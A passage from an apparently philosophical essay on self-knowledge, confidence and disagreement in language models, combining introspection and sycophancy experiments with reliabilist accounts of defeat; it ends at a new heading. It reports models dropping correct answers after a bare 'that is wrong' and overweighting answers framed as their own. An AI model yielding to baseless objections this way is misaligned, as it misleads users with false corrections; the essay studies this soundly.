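Singh and colleagues describe a study that is harder to explain away, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between products for imaginary buyers. The weights for features such as price or size were randomly generated and never appeared in the training data, so the model couldn't have guessed them from common sense. When the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the model's reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights driving its choices, and further training on accurate reports raised this to 0.74. But training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences along with the preferences themselves, in which case the model was remembering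 something about itself and not observing how it made a choice.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give another reason for caution. They showed the open-weight model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a pattern to its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. Early in training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). The released base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. The probe beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights. This information is very easy to find in the activations, and a model that reports it may be unable to report anything else about its computation.

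The same experiment also gives some support to the second claim. Nobody trained OLMo to report alterations, but through ordinary training on text it learned to report something that only a probe could detect before. Its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, however, when a pattern of the same relative strength was added at layer 6 instead of layer 0. A model might likewise report some signals of invention and miss others that a probe can detect just as easily.

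### Confidence and the decision to answer

The third claim has better support. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then saw them again with the option of declining to answer. The confidence implied by its token probabilities in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. Confidence had about ten times as much influence as the question's difficulty or wording, so the model wasn't just avoiding hard subjects. It was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 77%.

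To show that confidence causes this behaviour, the researchers altered it in Gemma 3 27B. They measured how the model's activations differed between questions where it strongly preferred answering over declining and questions where that preference was weak, using only questions it had answered correctly so that the difference wouldn't just reflect being right. On new questions, the model declined 28.2% without intervention, 66.5% when they subtracted this difference from its activations, and 7.0% when they added it. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence towards or away from the real answers, and about a quarter from a change in how much confidence the model needed to answer.

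The signal clearly guided the model, but it was only weakly related to whether the model's answers were right. Gemma got 53.7% right when it answered nearly all the questions and 59.2% right when it declined two thirds of them. If its confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones well, it should have done much better on the third it still answered. The signal may also partly represent readiness to answer, since the researchers derived it from the model's preference for answering over declining.

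GPT-4o also used its confidence, but it didn't follow instructions about it precisely. The researchers told it to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of about 46% it was already as likely to decline as to answer. Telling such a model to retract every answer with confidence below 70% might therefore make it retract many answers with higher confidence too.

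### Opposing advice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how a model responds when its answer is disputed, which is different from declining a question. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that a second model, which they had invented and given a stated accuracy, had chosen the same answer, the opposite answer or an answer they didn't reveal. Gemma could see its own first answer on half of the trials, and "xx" replaced it on the other half.

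Gemma changed its answer on 32.5% of trials where its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of those where it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, though this gave the model no new information about the city. In a separate test, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes displayed a wrong answer as the model's own. The model corrected this 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't merely copying the displayed answer.

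Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. When its own answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem recommends, whereas it gave supporting advice about the right weight. Someone who is 80% confident and meets disagreement from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should become

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

confident, and so should keep their answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave them at 37%, and they would switch. Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, which makes its advice worthless on a question with two options, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

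A model in an ordinary conversation can see what it has already said, so both biases affect it. In this experiment they partly cancelled, and after seeing opposing advice the model was about 9 percentage points too confident on average. An average can hide too much stubbornness about some answers and too much yielding on others. The model did respond to its own uncertainty, changing its mind more often when it had been less confident at first, but other influences distorted the result.

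### Whether the answer is the model's own

The boost in confidence from seeing its own answer would be reasonable if a model took having given an answer as a sign that it had good grounds. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this using four-option questions with only one correct answer. They presented each option in turn as the model's answer and asked how confident the model was, then repeated this with the option in the user's message. Coherent confidences for the four options would add up to 100%.

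Averaged over six open-weight models, confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. When the same options appeared as the user's answers, the total was between 135% and 243%. It should have been 100%, so the models were overconfident in both cases, but more so about answers attributed to them.

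The experimenters had chosen these answers, so the extra confidence can't have come from a memory of producing them or of having reasons for them. It came from the answers' place in the conversation, and it applied to wrong answers as well as right ones. This bias resembles giving one's own opinion extra weight because it is one's own, a policy that Kelly and Elga both reject. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is, which reduced the overconfidence. This mainly lowers the ratings, and lower ratings alone don't show which answers the model should keep after an objection.

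### An objection without a reason

The user in the running example says only "that is wrong". Tran sent Qwen2.5-7B almost the same message, "I think that's wrong", after it answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. The table compares this message with others that followed the same answers.

| The user's message | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) |
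|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Objects and gives no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| States a false answer without objecting | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states a false answer | 30 | 0 |
| States the true answer without objecting | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and states the true answer | 15 | 65 |

A bare objection made the model abandon 60% of its right answers and correct only 15% of its wrong ones. When the user simply stated an alternative, the model switched from a right answer to a false alternative almost as often (65% of cases) as from a wrong answer to a true one (70%).

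The model's internal signals should have allowed it to do better. On its first answers, both token probability and P(True) separated right from wrong with an AUROC of about 0.85. Yet after an objection, the model abandoned most of the answers that those signals would have favoured. The table doesn't prove that it ignored the signals, since it may have replaced many wrong answers with other wrong ones.

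The same model was more selective when the user let it abstain. Tran took the answers whose correctness hadn't changed when the model answered a second time, and asked it to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident. It did so for 94% of the wrong answers, but also for 62% of the right ones. That would leave roughly 43 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 90% of the remaining answers would be right. Information about its own reliability seems to affect the model's behaviour more when the user asks about its confidence than when the user says it is wrong.

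### Older and newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small. Tran's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the other results on disagreement come mainly from Gemma 3 12B, with similar biases in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. The newest commercial model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was still 8 to 22 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as its own. Other tendencies vary a good deal between models. When an objection named a false answer, Llama-3-8B lost 56 right answers out of 200 questions, while Microsoft's Phi-4 lost only 8.

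Some evidence suggests that self-reports improve as models become more capable. GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour less than one percentage point better than other models did, whereas GPT-4o's advantage over Llama was nearly 13 points. But Qwen-3-32B had no more private information about its correctness than models a quarter of its size. Today's leading models may give way to a bare objection far less often than Qwen2.5-7B did, but these experiments can't show whether that would be because they recognise which of their answers are well founded or because training has made them firmer in general.

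### Kelly's partial awareness and Lackey's justified confidence

Kelly's phrase "not utterly blind" sets a low standard, and the models seem to meet it for remembered facts. Their activations differ between recalled and invented answers, and their confidence affects whether they answer. If recognition requires only a fallible internal difference that has some effect on behaviour, a model can recognise that the date of Waterloo is better founded than the date of the treaty. If it requires a justified judgement that the evidence supports the answer, the case for saying that models recognise this is much weaker. Kelly's mathematician is aware of the quality of the proof, whereas much of a model's confidence can come from seeing an answer presented as its own. If recognition requires that these signals guide the model's responses, the models do fairly well when they are allowed to decline a question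 and badly when a user simply objects.

It would be unfair to disqualify models for inferring their reliability from cues, since people do this too. Psychologists call the sense that one could recognise an answer one can't recall a "feeling of knowing". Singh and colleagues cite work by Asher Koriat indicating that judgements about one's own memory can rest on cues such as familiarity rather than on access to the memory itself. They also cite Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues found something similar in models, where the names and nouns in a factual question accounted for much of a probe's success. A cue's usefulness depends on how well it tracks the quality of the answer and whether it still has an effect under pressure. By this standard, an unfamiliar name is a useful cue, but an answer's appearing in one's own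 voice is not.

Lackey asks for more than Kelly, because she requires a high degree of confidence that is also justified. If seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence from 74% to 95%, at most the 74% can count towards her condition. The rest is unjustified confidence, which, as Besong points out, is no reason to stand firm. The models' excessive yielding doesn't correct this, because a model that drops a well-founded date at the first objection isn't responding to the strength of its justification either.

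Models meet her second condition, personal information, even less well. One of the most useful things a model could know about itself in a disagreement is whether it tends to give way under pressure. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict whether it would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and it was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama had learned to predict its own behavior, but no better than another model trained on the same data.

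## Reliability without access, and whether disagreement defeats it

Lackey's norm requires self-knowledge that models mostly lack, but on a reliabilist theory the date the model gives for Waterloo can be justified without it. However, a norm for disagreement concerns what happens to justification after someone objects, and reliabilists have had great trouble explaining how an objection could remove it.

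### How a process justifies a belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces reliabilism to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman, who wanted to explain justification without using notions that already presuppose it, such as rationality. Suppose Arthur justifiably believes two things that together entail a third, but he believes the third only because he hopes it is true. He has excellent grounds for this third belief, yet it is unjustified, so justification must depend on how a belief arose. Wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields a high enough proportion of true beliefs. He left the threshold vague, though it has to be well above half.

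For an inference to justify its conclusion, its premises must also be justified, because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. When a model dates Waterloo by recalling that Napoleon escaped from Elba early in 1815, its answer is justified only if that recollection also came from a reliable process.

David Armstrong compared beliefs that amount to knowledge to the readings of a good thermometer, which needs no information about its own accuracy. A language model suits this theory better than a person does in one respect, because researchers can put thousands of questions to the same weights and count the correct answers.

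The belief-forming process may also extend beyond the model. Sanford Goldberg argues that whether a belief based on testimony is justified depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed their own belief. If so, a model that repeats a popular myth about a battle may lack justification even though its recall works perfectly. Frise points out that reliability can also change over time. A process that names prime ministers may be reliable when training ends and less so after every election, and reliabilists have not settled which period counts.

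### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour objects to reliabilism with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the claim that clairvoyance exists or that he has this power. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, with no experience to support it. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, although a reliable process produced it. A language model produces the date of the Battle of Waterloo in much the same way, so anyone who agrees with BonJour has a reason to deny that its answer is justified.

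Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and that they judge Norman harshly because clairvoyance resembles methods on their bad list. This explains the intuition, but people's verdict on language models will depend on how they think of a model's recall. They will approve of it if they see it as a kind of memory, but not if they see it as guessing the next word.

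Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a basic belief, one that doesn't rest on inference, is justified only if it comes from a "primal system". Such a system developed through learning together with innate constraints, and it delivers its results without any reasoning that the believer could introspect. Norman's power seems to fail this condition, since it sounds more like the result of radioactive waste or surgery. A model's recall seems to meet it, since it developed through training within a fixed architecture, but a date that an engineer had written directly into the weights might not. The condition suits language models unusually well because it treats the lack of introspective access as normal for basic beliefs.

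Goldman also briefly suggested that Norman's belief starts out justified but something defeats it. This reply is less favorable to a model, because Norman has no evidence about clairvoyants, while a recent model's training text contains many statements that language models make things up. If those statements count as the model's evidence, they may defeat even its answer about Waterloo before any user objects, unless it also has evidence that it rarely gets famous dates wrong.

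### Which process produced the date

The process that produces a belief can be described more or less broadly, and how reliable it counts as depends on the description. In an example from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of a window one sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The process could be perception, vision, or the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Choosing one of these seems arbitrary. This is the generality problem, and in the case of the treaty date, the choice can determine whether the belief counts as justified. The figures below are illustrative, and the last column assumes that justification requires 90% reliability.

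| Process that produced "14 March 1834" | Share of its answers that are right | Is the date justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The model answering factual questions | 92% | Yes |
| The model answering questions about treaties | 60% | No |
| The model answering questions this obscure | 35% | No |
| The model inventing a date | 10% | No |
| The model giving this date in answer to this question | 0% if the date is false, 100% if it happens to be true | Depends on luck |

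Grouping answers by how obscure their topics are gives the right result here, but the model's answer about an equally obscure treaty would then also count as unjustified, even if the training text records that treaty's date. Conciliationists also have to choose a class of questions, but they need one for which the model has evidence, whereas reliabilists need the one that determines whether the answer is justified, even if nobody knows which one that is.

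Erik Olsson proposes using the descriptions that ordinary people choose. When Eleanor Rosch and colleagues asked people to name objects, at least 530 of 540 responses used the same mid-level word, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Martin Jönsson found similar agreement on the verbs people use for how someone reached a conclusion. People might say that a model "remembered" the date of Waterloo and "made up" the treaty date, which would give the right verdicts. But they could choose those verbs only if they already knew which date the model had remembered and which it had made up.

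Lyons looks for the answer in psychology. He identifies a process by its algorithm together with the variables that affect it in a lawlike way, as lighting affects vision. A language model runs the same algorithm on every question, so the algorithm alone would group all its answers together, while a list of every activation would pick out a single answer. One candidate for a useful variable between these extremes is how far the answer depends on what the model has stored about the question's subject, which Cheang and colleagues measured. Their figures imply that LLaMA's recall was correct at most about 71% of the time on their questions, so reliabilists would have to distinguish recall of well-documented facts from recall in general.

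Dividing processes too finely leads back to the bottom row of the table. James Beebe recommends choosing the broadest class that no further factor divides into more and less reliable parts. Dutant and Olsson reply that this either fails to pick out a unique class or makes reliability the same as truth.

Juan Comesaña, another reliabilist, argues that any theory on which beliefs must be based on evidence faces a similar problem, because it has to explain what basing is. Kelly's view, for example, would have to specify which of a model's internal processes count as basing an answer on the training text. Goldman adds that people can recognise reliability without describing the process exactly. If Geraldine keeps sinking more than 80% of her basketball shots, a friend can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. In the same way, an observer can tell that a model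 is reliable about famous battles. This helps less with the treaty, because the observer still has to decide which other answers to group the treaty answer with.

The distinction between recalling and inventing seems best for the running example because it depends on how the model produces the date, it separates the two cases, and the model needn't be aware of it.

### An objection that comes too late

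In *Unreasonable knowledge*, Lasonen Aarnio (2010) describes Suzy, who sees a red object in normal light and comes to know that it is red. A highly reliable authority then wrongly tells her that a lamp is making it look red. Most people think that Suzy no longer knows the object's colour, even if she keeps her belief. But good eyesight had already produced the belief before the authority spoke, and it is hard to see how the testimony could make that process unreliable.

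One might say that Suzy now relies on a different process, such as vision combined with ignoring evidence about the lighting. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, doubts that this reply works in general, because redescribing the process would have to reveal an unreliable one in every case of defeat. Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, add that testimony may have no effect on a stubborn person, in which case it is as irrelevant to a description of the process as the day of the week.

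A language model, by contrast, computes its reply to an objection from the whole conversation, including the objection itself. If the model's belief is whatever it is now disposed to say in this conversation, a new process has produced that belief. The belief keeps its original basis only if it is a lasting disposition stored in the weights.

The new process can be much worse than the old one. In Tran's experiment, a bare objection reduced the number of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly from 119 to 60 out of 200, or from about 60% to 30%. But the 30% covers all its replies to the objection. Of the answers it kept, 48 were right and anywhere from 0 to 69 could have been wrong, depending on how often it replaced one wrong answer with another. The reliability of keeping an answer was therefore somewhere between 41% and 100%. The generality problem applies to the response to an objection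 as well as to the original answer.

### Other processes the believer could have used

Goldman proposed that a belief is defeated if the believer has another reliable process available and would have given up the belief had they used that process too. Suzy, for instance, could have trusted the authority. Goldman doesn't count gathering new evidence as an available process, but he does count recalling evidence the believer already has and working out what follows from it. A belief is therefore not defeated merely because there is a critic the believer has never consulted.

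Beddor objects that Goldman's clause implies defeat where there is none. In Beddor's example, Harry sees a tree and believes that it is there. He is also very good at predicting what Peter Unger, a thoroughgoing sceptic in 1975, would advise, and he would follow that advice if he thought about it. He isn't thinking about Unger, but the clause implies that his belief is defeated. In a variant, the sceptic is accurate about everything except trees, so following the advice is a reliable process overall. Such cases are far-fetched for people, but language models can imitate almost anyone. If a model could imitate an accurate but overcautious historian, and would then withdraw its date for Waterloo, the clause would imply that the date was already defeated before anyone objected.

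The clause can also miss a defeater. Suppose Masha tells Clarence that her department will advertise a job. Victor, who heads the department, then tells him that it has cancelled the search, but Clarence hates Victor too much ever to believe him. No available process would change his mind, so the clause counts his belief as still justified. Beddor later concedes in *Reasons for Reliabilism* that a version based on dispositions could handle this case, since Clarence's hatred masks a general disposition to trust testimony. A model that never backed down might similarly retain a general disposition to learn from what users tell it.

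Baker-Hytch and Benton raise a different problem. A friend tells Jane that the bank opens on Saturdays, and she believes it. Tom confidently tells her it doesn't. Tom is a habitual liar, so trusting him isn't reliable, and under Goldman's clause his word doesn't defeat her belief. But Jane has no reason to distrust him, so it seems she should give up her belief. Under the clause, "that is wrong" might defeat a model's answer when an archivist says it but not when someone guessing does, even if the model can't tell them apart.

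Beddor's own account explains defeat in terms of reasons. A reason is an input to a reliable process available to the believer. Hearing something from a generally reliable person is a reason to believe it, because trusting such people is a reliable process. Reasons defeat a belief if they count against it or against its grounds, unless further reasons defeat them. When an accomplished professor wrongly tells a student that a sound proof contains a mistake, the student's belief in the theorem is defeated, even though the theorem is a logical truth. Beddor reaches a conclusion much like Kelly's about the rejected proof, without requiring the student to see how good the proof was.

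In *Defeat*, Simion objects that an input to a reliable process needn't be a reason. Suppose an implant gives you a random fact from an encyclopedia whenever you see a cow. The process is highly reliable, but seeing a cow is no reason to believe something about the Byzantine Empire. If an odd phrase in a question reliably led a model to give a treaty's correct date, Beddor's account would apparently count the phrase as the model's reason.

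### Changing the process, or what counts as similar

Constantin argues in *Epistemic Defeat* that a defeater introduces an incompatibility among a person's beliefs and prompts a structured re-evaluation. A belief that survives doesn't regain its original justification, because it now rests on the new reasoning instead of the original perception or memory. Constantin uses this account to argue for conciliationism. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) questions whether the basis has to change, since a stubborn person may keep the old belief on its old basis. The change is more plausible for a model, whose reply always comes from a new computation. But that computation may produce a habitual apology without comparing the user's reliability with the model's own.

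*Reliabilism and Defeat* describes a case in which Una and Bianca measure the temperature on Mars with a reliable thermometer, and both believe the reading. Bianca then takes a second reading, which differs from the first, and ignores it. Both beliefs would be wrong exactly when the first reading is wrong, so it is puzzling how Bianca's could be less reliable than Una's.

The paper's solution is to count beliefs as similar only if they belong to similar overall states of mind, including any evidence the person ignores. Beliefs based on a single reading are usually true, but beliefs held despite a conflicting reading are true only about half the time. Similar beliefs can also have different contents. Someone who believes whatever formula they draw from a bag of theorems and falsehoods is unreliable, even if they draw a theorem, which couldn't have been false. Evidence about the fact, the instrument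 and one's own reasoning can then all defeat a belief in the same way, by making such beliefs less likely to be true. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating one's reasoning as an instrument can't accommodate genuine uncertainty about what rationality requires. This objection matters less for the treaty, where the doubt is whether the model recalled a date or made it up.

In the earlier illustrative example, 98% of disputed answers about famous dates were right, but only 6% of all disputed answers were. The answer about Waterloo stays justified if only famous dates count as similar to it, but not if every date the model gives with 95% confidence counts. *Reliabilism and Defeat* gives recent causes of a state of mind more weight than remote ones. The training documents are remote causes, but an internal signal that marks a date as recalled is a recent one. That signal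 could keep the date of Waterloo in a different class from the invented date even if the model couldn't report the signal. This account therefore suits a system without access to its internal states, provided those states differ in the right way.

Baker-Hytch and Benton worry that giving so much weight to similar experiences leads to scepticism, because a brain in a vat could have the same experiences as an ordinary person. *Reliabilism and Defeat* replies that such cases are very unlikely, so they barely affect how often similar beliefs are true.

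Counting ignored evidence causes another problem, because it can support a belief as well as undermine it. Suppose a model invents the date 14 March 1834, and the user pastes in a reference page that happens to give the same date. The model ignores the page and repeats its answer merely to be consistent. Dates that match such a page are usually right, so the answer might now count as justified, although the page played no part in it. The paper calls this problem "uplift" and tries to avoid it by requiring a belief to be reliable both given its own causal history and given the believer's whole state of mind, for sufficiently similar reasons. The invented date fails the first requirement because inventing dates is unreliable. But the paper doesn't define similarity exactly, so part of the generality problem remains.

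### Knowledge without reasonableness

Lasonen Aarnio thinks that Suzy may still know the object's colour. If knowledge is belief that could not easily have been false, the misleading testimony need not take it away, since Suzy's eyes and the lighting are as good as before. But Suzy is not being reasonable, because reasonable people manage their beliefs by policies that generally lead to knowledge. People who trust their eyes despite evidence that something is wrong will often make mistakes, because such evidence usually isn't misleading. Lasonen Aarnio compares Suzy to a mountaineer who reaches a summit by carrying no spare gas and turning back dangerously late, and whose methods we can criticise even though the climb succeeded.

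On this account, most people deny that Suzy knows because people ordinarily get knowledge by being reasonable. A model that dismissed every objection might likewise know the date of Waterloo, but the criticism applies to its disposition to dismiss objections, which would also make it defend the invented treaty date.

A model that gives way too easily may lose knowledge even when it keeps a right answer. Lasonen Aarnio allows that a belief can become unsafe if the person could easily have switched to a false one. When Qwen2.5-7B kept a right answer after a bare objection, it might easily have given a false one, so by this standard too it may not have known the answer. The objection would then have removed the model's knowledge by making its answers unstable, even if the model didn't understand the objection as evidence.

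Baker-Hytch and Benton also think that knowledge can survive apparent defeat, and they criticise the idea that defeaters work by lowering probabilities. Suppose you see red widgets in a factory, and someone tells you that red lights are shining on them. If your evidence includes the fact that the widgets are red, that fact has a probability of 1 on your evidence, and the testimony can't lower it. If your evidence includes only the fact that they *look* red, the testimony can lower the probability that they are red. But then your original evidence never favoured the hypothesis that they are red over the hypothesis that they merely look red, since the second predicts their appearance at least as well, and it is hard to explain how you knew their colour in the first place.

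To explain why knowledge can seem to be defeated, they appeal to a norm that one should believe only what one knows. Someone who accepts this norm and comes to think that they don't know something should stop believing it, even if they do know it. Similarly, a driver who thinks a traffic light is red should stop, even if the light is green.

### Objections with and without reasons

Suppose the user objects to the date of Waterloo, either by saying only "that is wrong" or by adding that the operator is running a damaged copy of the model that gets half its dates wrong. In this example, the model is undamaged, so both objections are misleading. The table shows how each account most naturally applies.

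| Account | "That is wrong" | The objection with the report of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's clause | Defeats the date if trusting this user is reliable and would have made the model drop it. | The same test applies, but accepting the report is more likely to make the model drop the date. |
| Beddor | Is a reason against the date if trusting such users is reliable. | Is also a reason to distrust the model's recall, unless something defeats the report. |
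| Constantin | Prompts a re-evaluation if it conflicts with what the model believes. | Also makes the model's reliability part of what it must re-evaluate. |
| *Reliabilism and Defeat* | Defeats the date if too few dates that survive such objections are true. | Defeats the date if too few dates that survive such reports are true. |
| Lasonen Aarnio | Knowledge may survive. Ignoring the objection is unreasonable if ignoring such remarks generally leads to error. | Knowledge may survive, but ignoring a credible report is unreasonable. |
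| Baker-Hytch and Benton | The model need not drop the date. | The model should drop the date if it comes to think that it doesn't know it, though it may still know it. |

Baker-Hytch and Benton give the clearest example of a bare denial that one may ignore. Someone who feels cold doesn't have to stop believing it whenever another person says "you are not cold". The analogy with Waterloo is imperfect, because people usually know better than others whether they feel cold, whereas a user may know more history than the model. A bare objection also gives the model less information about what might have gone wrong. The user may have checked a reference book or may only want to see how the model responds.

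The report of damage gives the model a reason to distrust both dates, but it can affect the treaty date's justification only if that date had some justification to begin with. If the report were true, even the date of Waterloo might have come from an unreliable process. A reliabilist could then say that the Waterloo date was never justified, without appealing to defeat.

### Whether knowing less about oneself protects a belief

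If an objection can defeat a belief only when the believer grasps that they may be unreliable, then no objection could defeat the well-founded answers of a model that couldn't think about its own reliability. Developers could then make a model's well-founded answers harder to defeat by removing what little self-knowledge it had.

Accounts that tie defeat to the believer's actual psychology are the most vulnerable to this argument. John Greco explains defeat by a disposition to give up one belief on acquiring another. Simion objects that someone too stubborn to revise any belief would then have no defeaters. Constantin's account faces a similar problem if re-evaluation begins only when the believer notices an incompatibility.

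Lackey's account is less vulnerable because, as Graham and Lyons explain in *The Structure of Defeat*, it recognises defeaters that a person ought to believe as well as those they do believe. In one of her examples, an otherwise reliable optometrist wrongly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost useless, and Alice, for no good reason, refuses to believe it. When she then sees a car accident, the diagnosis still defeats her belief that it happened. But if Alice could not understand claims about her own eyesight, it would be less clear that she ought to believe them.

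The argument covers fewer objections than it seems to. A model can treat "that is wrong" as testimony about the date, without thinking about itself. Lacking self-knowledge would mainly protect the model from undercutting defeaters, such as the report of damage. For a reliabilist, it also wouldn't protect the claim about the invented treaty date, because that claim was never justified.

A theory of justification would still be seriously flawed if it protected a model's answers from defeat because the model can't doubt itself. Suppose two copies of a model give the same dates, but only one copy can think about its own reliability. An operator whose reports are usually accurate tells both that they are damaged. If most dates given after such reports are wrong, the copy that can't doubt itself is no more likely to be right than the other, and a user would be foolish to trust it more. Reliabilists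 in particular can't accept that its answers are better justified, since they connect justification with truth.

A model also shouldn't lose justification merely because it doubts itself. Graham and Lyons argue that an unjustified belief, such as one caused by a brain tumour, can't defeat a belief for which someone has strong evidence. Bergmann's principle implies that training a model to be too agreeable could destroy its justification for good answers just by making it doubt them, and Graham and Lyons would therefore reject that implication.

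The result is easier to accept if it concerns criticism instead of justification. Under Baker-Hytch and Benton's norm, people should drop a belief if they come to think they don't know it. A model that can't think this can't violate the norm, but this inability doesn't give it any knowledge. If the operator's report is false, both copies may still know the date of Waterloo. The copy that can doubt itself is open to an additional criticism if it concludes it doesn't know the date but keeps asserting it.

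Simion treats defeaters as facts that one is in a position to know and that lower the probability of one's belief on one's evidence, so people can't escape defeat by not paying attention. Bill, a scientist who stops listening whenever a woman speaks, has a defeater when a female colleague explains a flaw in his experiment, even though he takes in none of it. A model that overlooked an operator's warning in a long document would presumably have one too. But a model that can't learn about its own reliability may not be in a position to know what the warning implies about that reliability, so it could still escape defeat.

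*Reliabilism and Defeat* avoids the self-knowledge requirement more completely. The operator's report of damage counts against both copies once it is part of their overall state, even if neither can think about reliability. How much it counts depends on how often dates given after such reports are wrong. If such reports were usually false, a model could remain justified in giving the date of Waterloo after receiving one, even if it had no way of knowing they were usually false.

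## Judging the trained disposition instead of the single response

Suzy, who ignored a warning about the lighting, may still know that the object is red, but Lasonen-Aarnio criticises her for ignoring evidence in a way that usually leads to error. This kind of criticism concerns dispositions, or stable tendencies to respond in certain ways, and it applies to a model whether or not the model knows its dispositions.

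### Being right through a bad tendency

Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, distinguishes between succeeding in a particular case and manifesting a good disposition. In her main example, Lobelia passes the time in a hut in the Pyrenees by working on real forensic cases. She assesses one competently and comes to know that Penelope committed the crime. A friend who specialises in expedition medicine then examines her and says that she has hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while it still seems fine to them. The friend is mistaken, because people don't normally develop hypoxia at that altitude. Lobelia ignores the warning and keeps her belief.

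Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that Lobelia, like Suzy, may keep her knowledge, but criticises the disposition that made her ignore the warning. Lobelia could not be disposed to ignore such warnings only when they are mistaken, because faulty reasoning would have seemed just as good to her. Similarly, climbers check all their knots because they can't be disposed to check only the bad ones.

Lasonen-Aarnio evaluates a disposition by averaging the value of its results across the cases in which it would operate, with more weight on the more normal cases. A belief deserves a positive evaluation if it manifests the best disposition the person could feasibly have manifested, or one close to it. Suppose that keeping a true belief is worth 1, keeping a false one −2 and suspending judgement 0. Suppose also that 90% of hypoxia warnings are accurate, that people with hypoxia reach false conclusions 80% of the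 time, and that everyone else is right. Someone who ignores these warnings will keep a false belief in 72% of cases and score −1.16 on average, so suspending judgement is better. If Lobelia had learned only of a 10% chance of hypoxia, keeping her belief would score 0.76. If a false belief does more harm than a true one does good, suspending judgement is better whenever at least half of the beliefs would be false.

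Judging a disposition is different from blaming someone for having it. If Lobelia's community had taught her that obstinacy was a virtue, she might be blameless, but her disposition would be just as bad. The same applies to a model whose developers trained it to be obstinate. Useful side effects don't make a disposition better either. Someone terrified of spiders might reason better about everything else by always believing that none are nearby, but this disposition still produces false beliefs about spiders. A similar problem would arise for a model that conceded the date of Waterloo to keep a user in a good mood for later corrections.

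A belief can fit the evidence and still manifest a bad disposition. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, applies this to akrasia, which she explains as a tendency to respond wrongly to conclusive and conspicuous reasons. A model that insisted on its date for Waterloo while calling it a guess might have this tendency, even though the documents supported the date.

### What a model could feasibly do

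Lasonen-Aarnio argues in *Perspectives and Good Dispositions* that Lobelia's problem is a limit on which dispositions are feasible, though it may look like a lack of access to the quality of her own reasoning. She starts from a well-known case in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts and the water is rising. If you block the shaft they are in, all ten live, and if you block the other, all ten die. If you block neither, one dies. You don't know which shaft they are in, so it seems you should block neither, even though this is certain not to be the best option.

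A common explanation is that what you ought to do depends on the information you have, but people can also lack access to facts about their own information. Suppose you calculated the expected values of three options, A, B and C. C had 9, and one of the other two had 10 while the other had 0. You have forgotten which of A and B was better and have no time to recalculate. You should choose C, although you know it doesn't maximise expected value. Lasonen-Aarnio's explanation covers both cases. You have no feasible way of reliably picking the best option, but you can reliably pick one that is nearly as good.

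This matters for the dispute about self-knowledge because Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes being able to know which case one is in from being disposed to respond differently in different cases. Lobelia might work out that the warning is misleading, but she would have been just as obstinate if it had been accurate. Conversely, a model could be unable to say which of its dates are invented but still be disposed to give up only those. On Lasonen-Aarnio's account, that model would deserve a positive evaluation.

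What is feasible is less clear for a model than for a person. Lasonen-Aarnio ties feasibility to broad cognitive architecture, setting aside distortions such as fatigue, prejudice and drugs. If the feasible dispositions are only those the model's present weights allow, a model trained to yield to everyone may be doing the best it can. If they include those that any weights fitting the architecture would allow, no wrong answer would be excusable, because developers could have trained the model on the treaty itself. A reasonable compromise is to count dispositions that training could produce using information already in the model. The model should then give up the invented date if its activations mark that date as invented, even if its present training keeps it from using that information.

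### Faria's two norms

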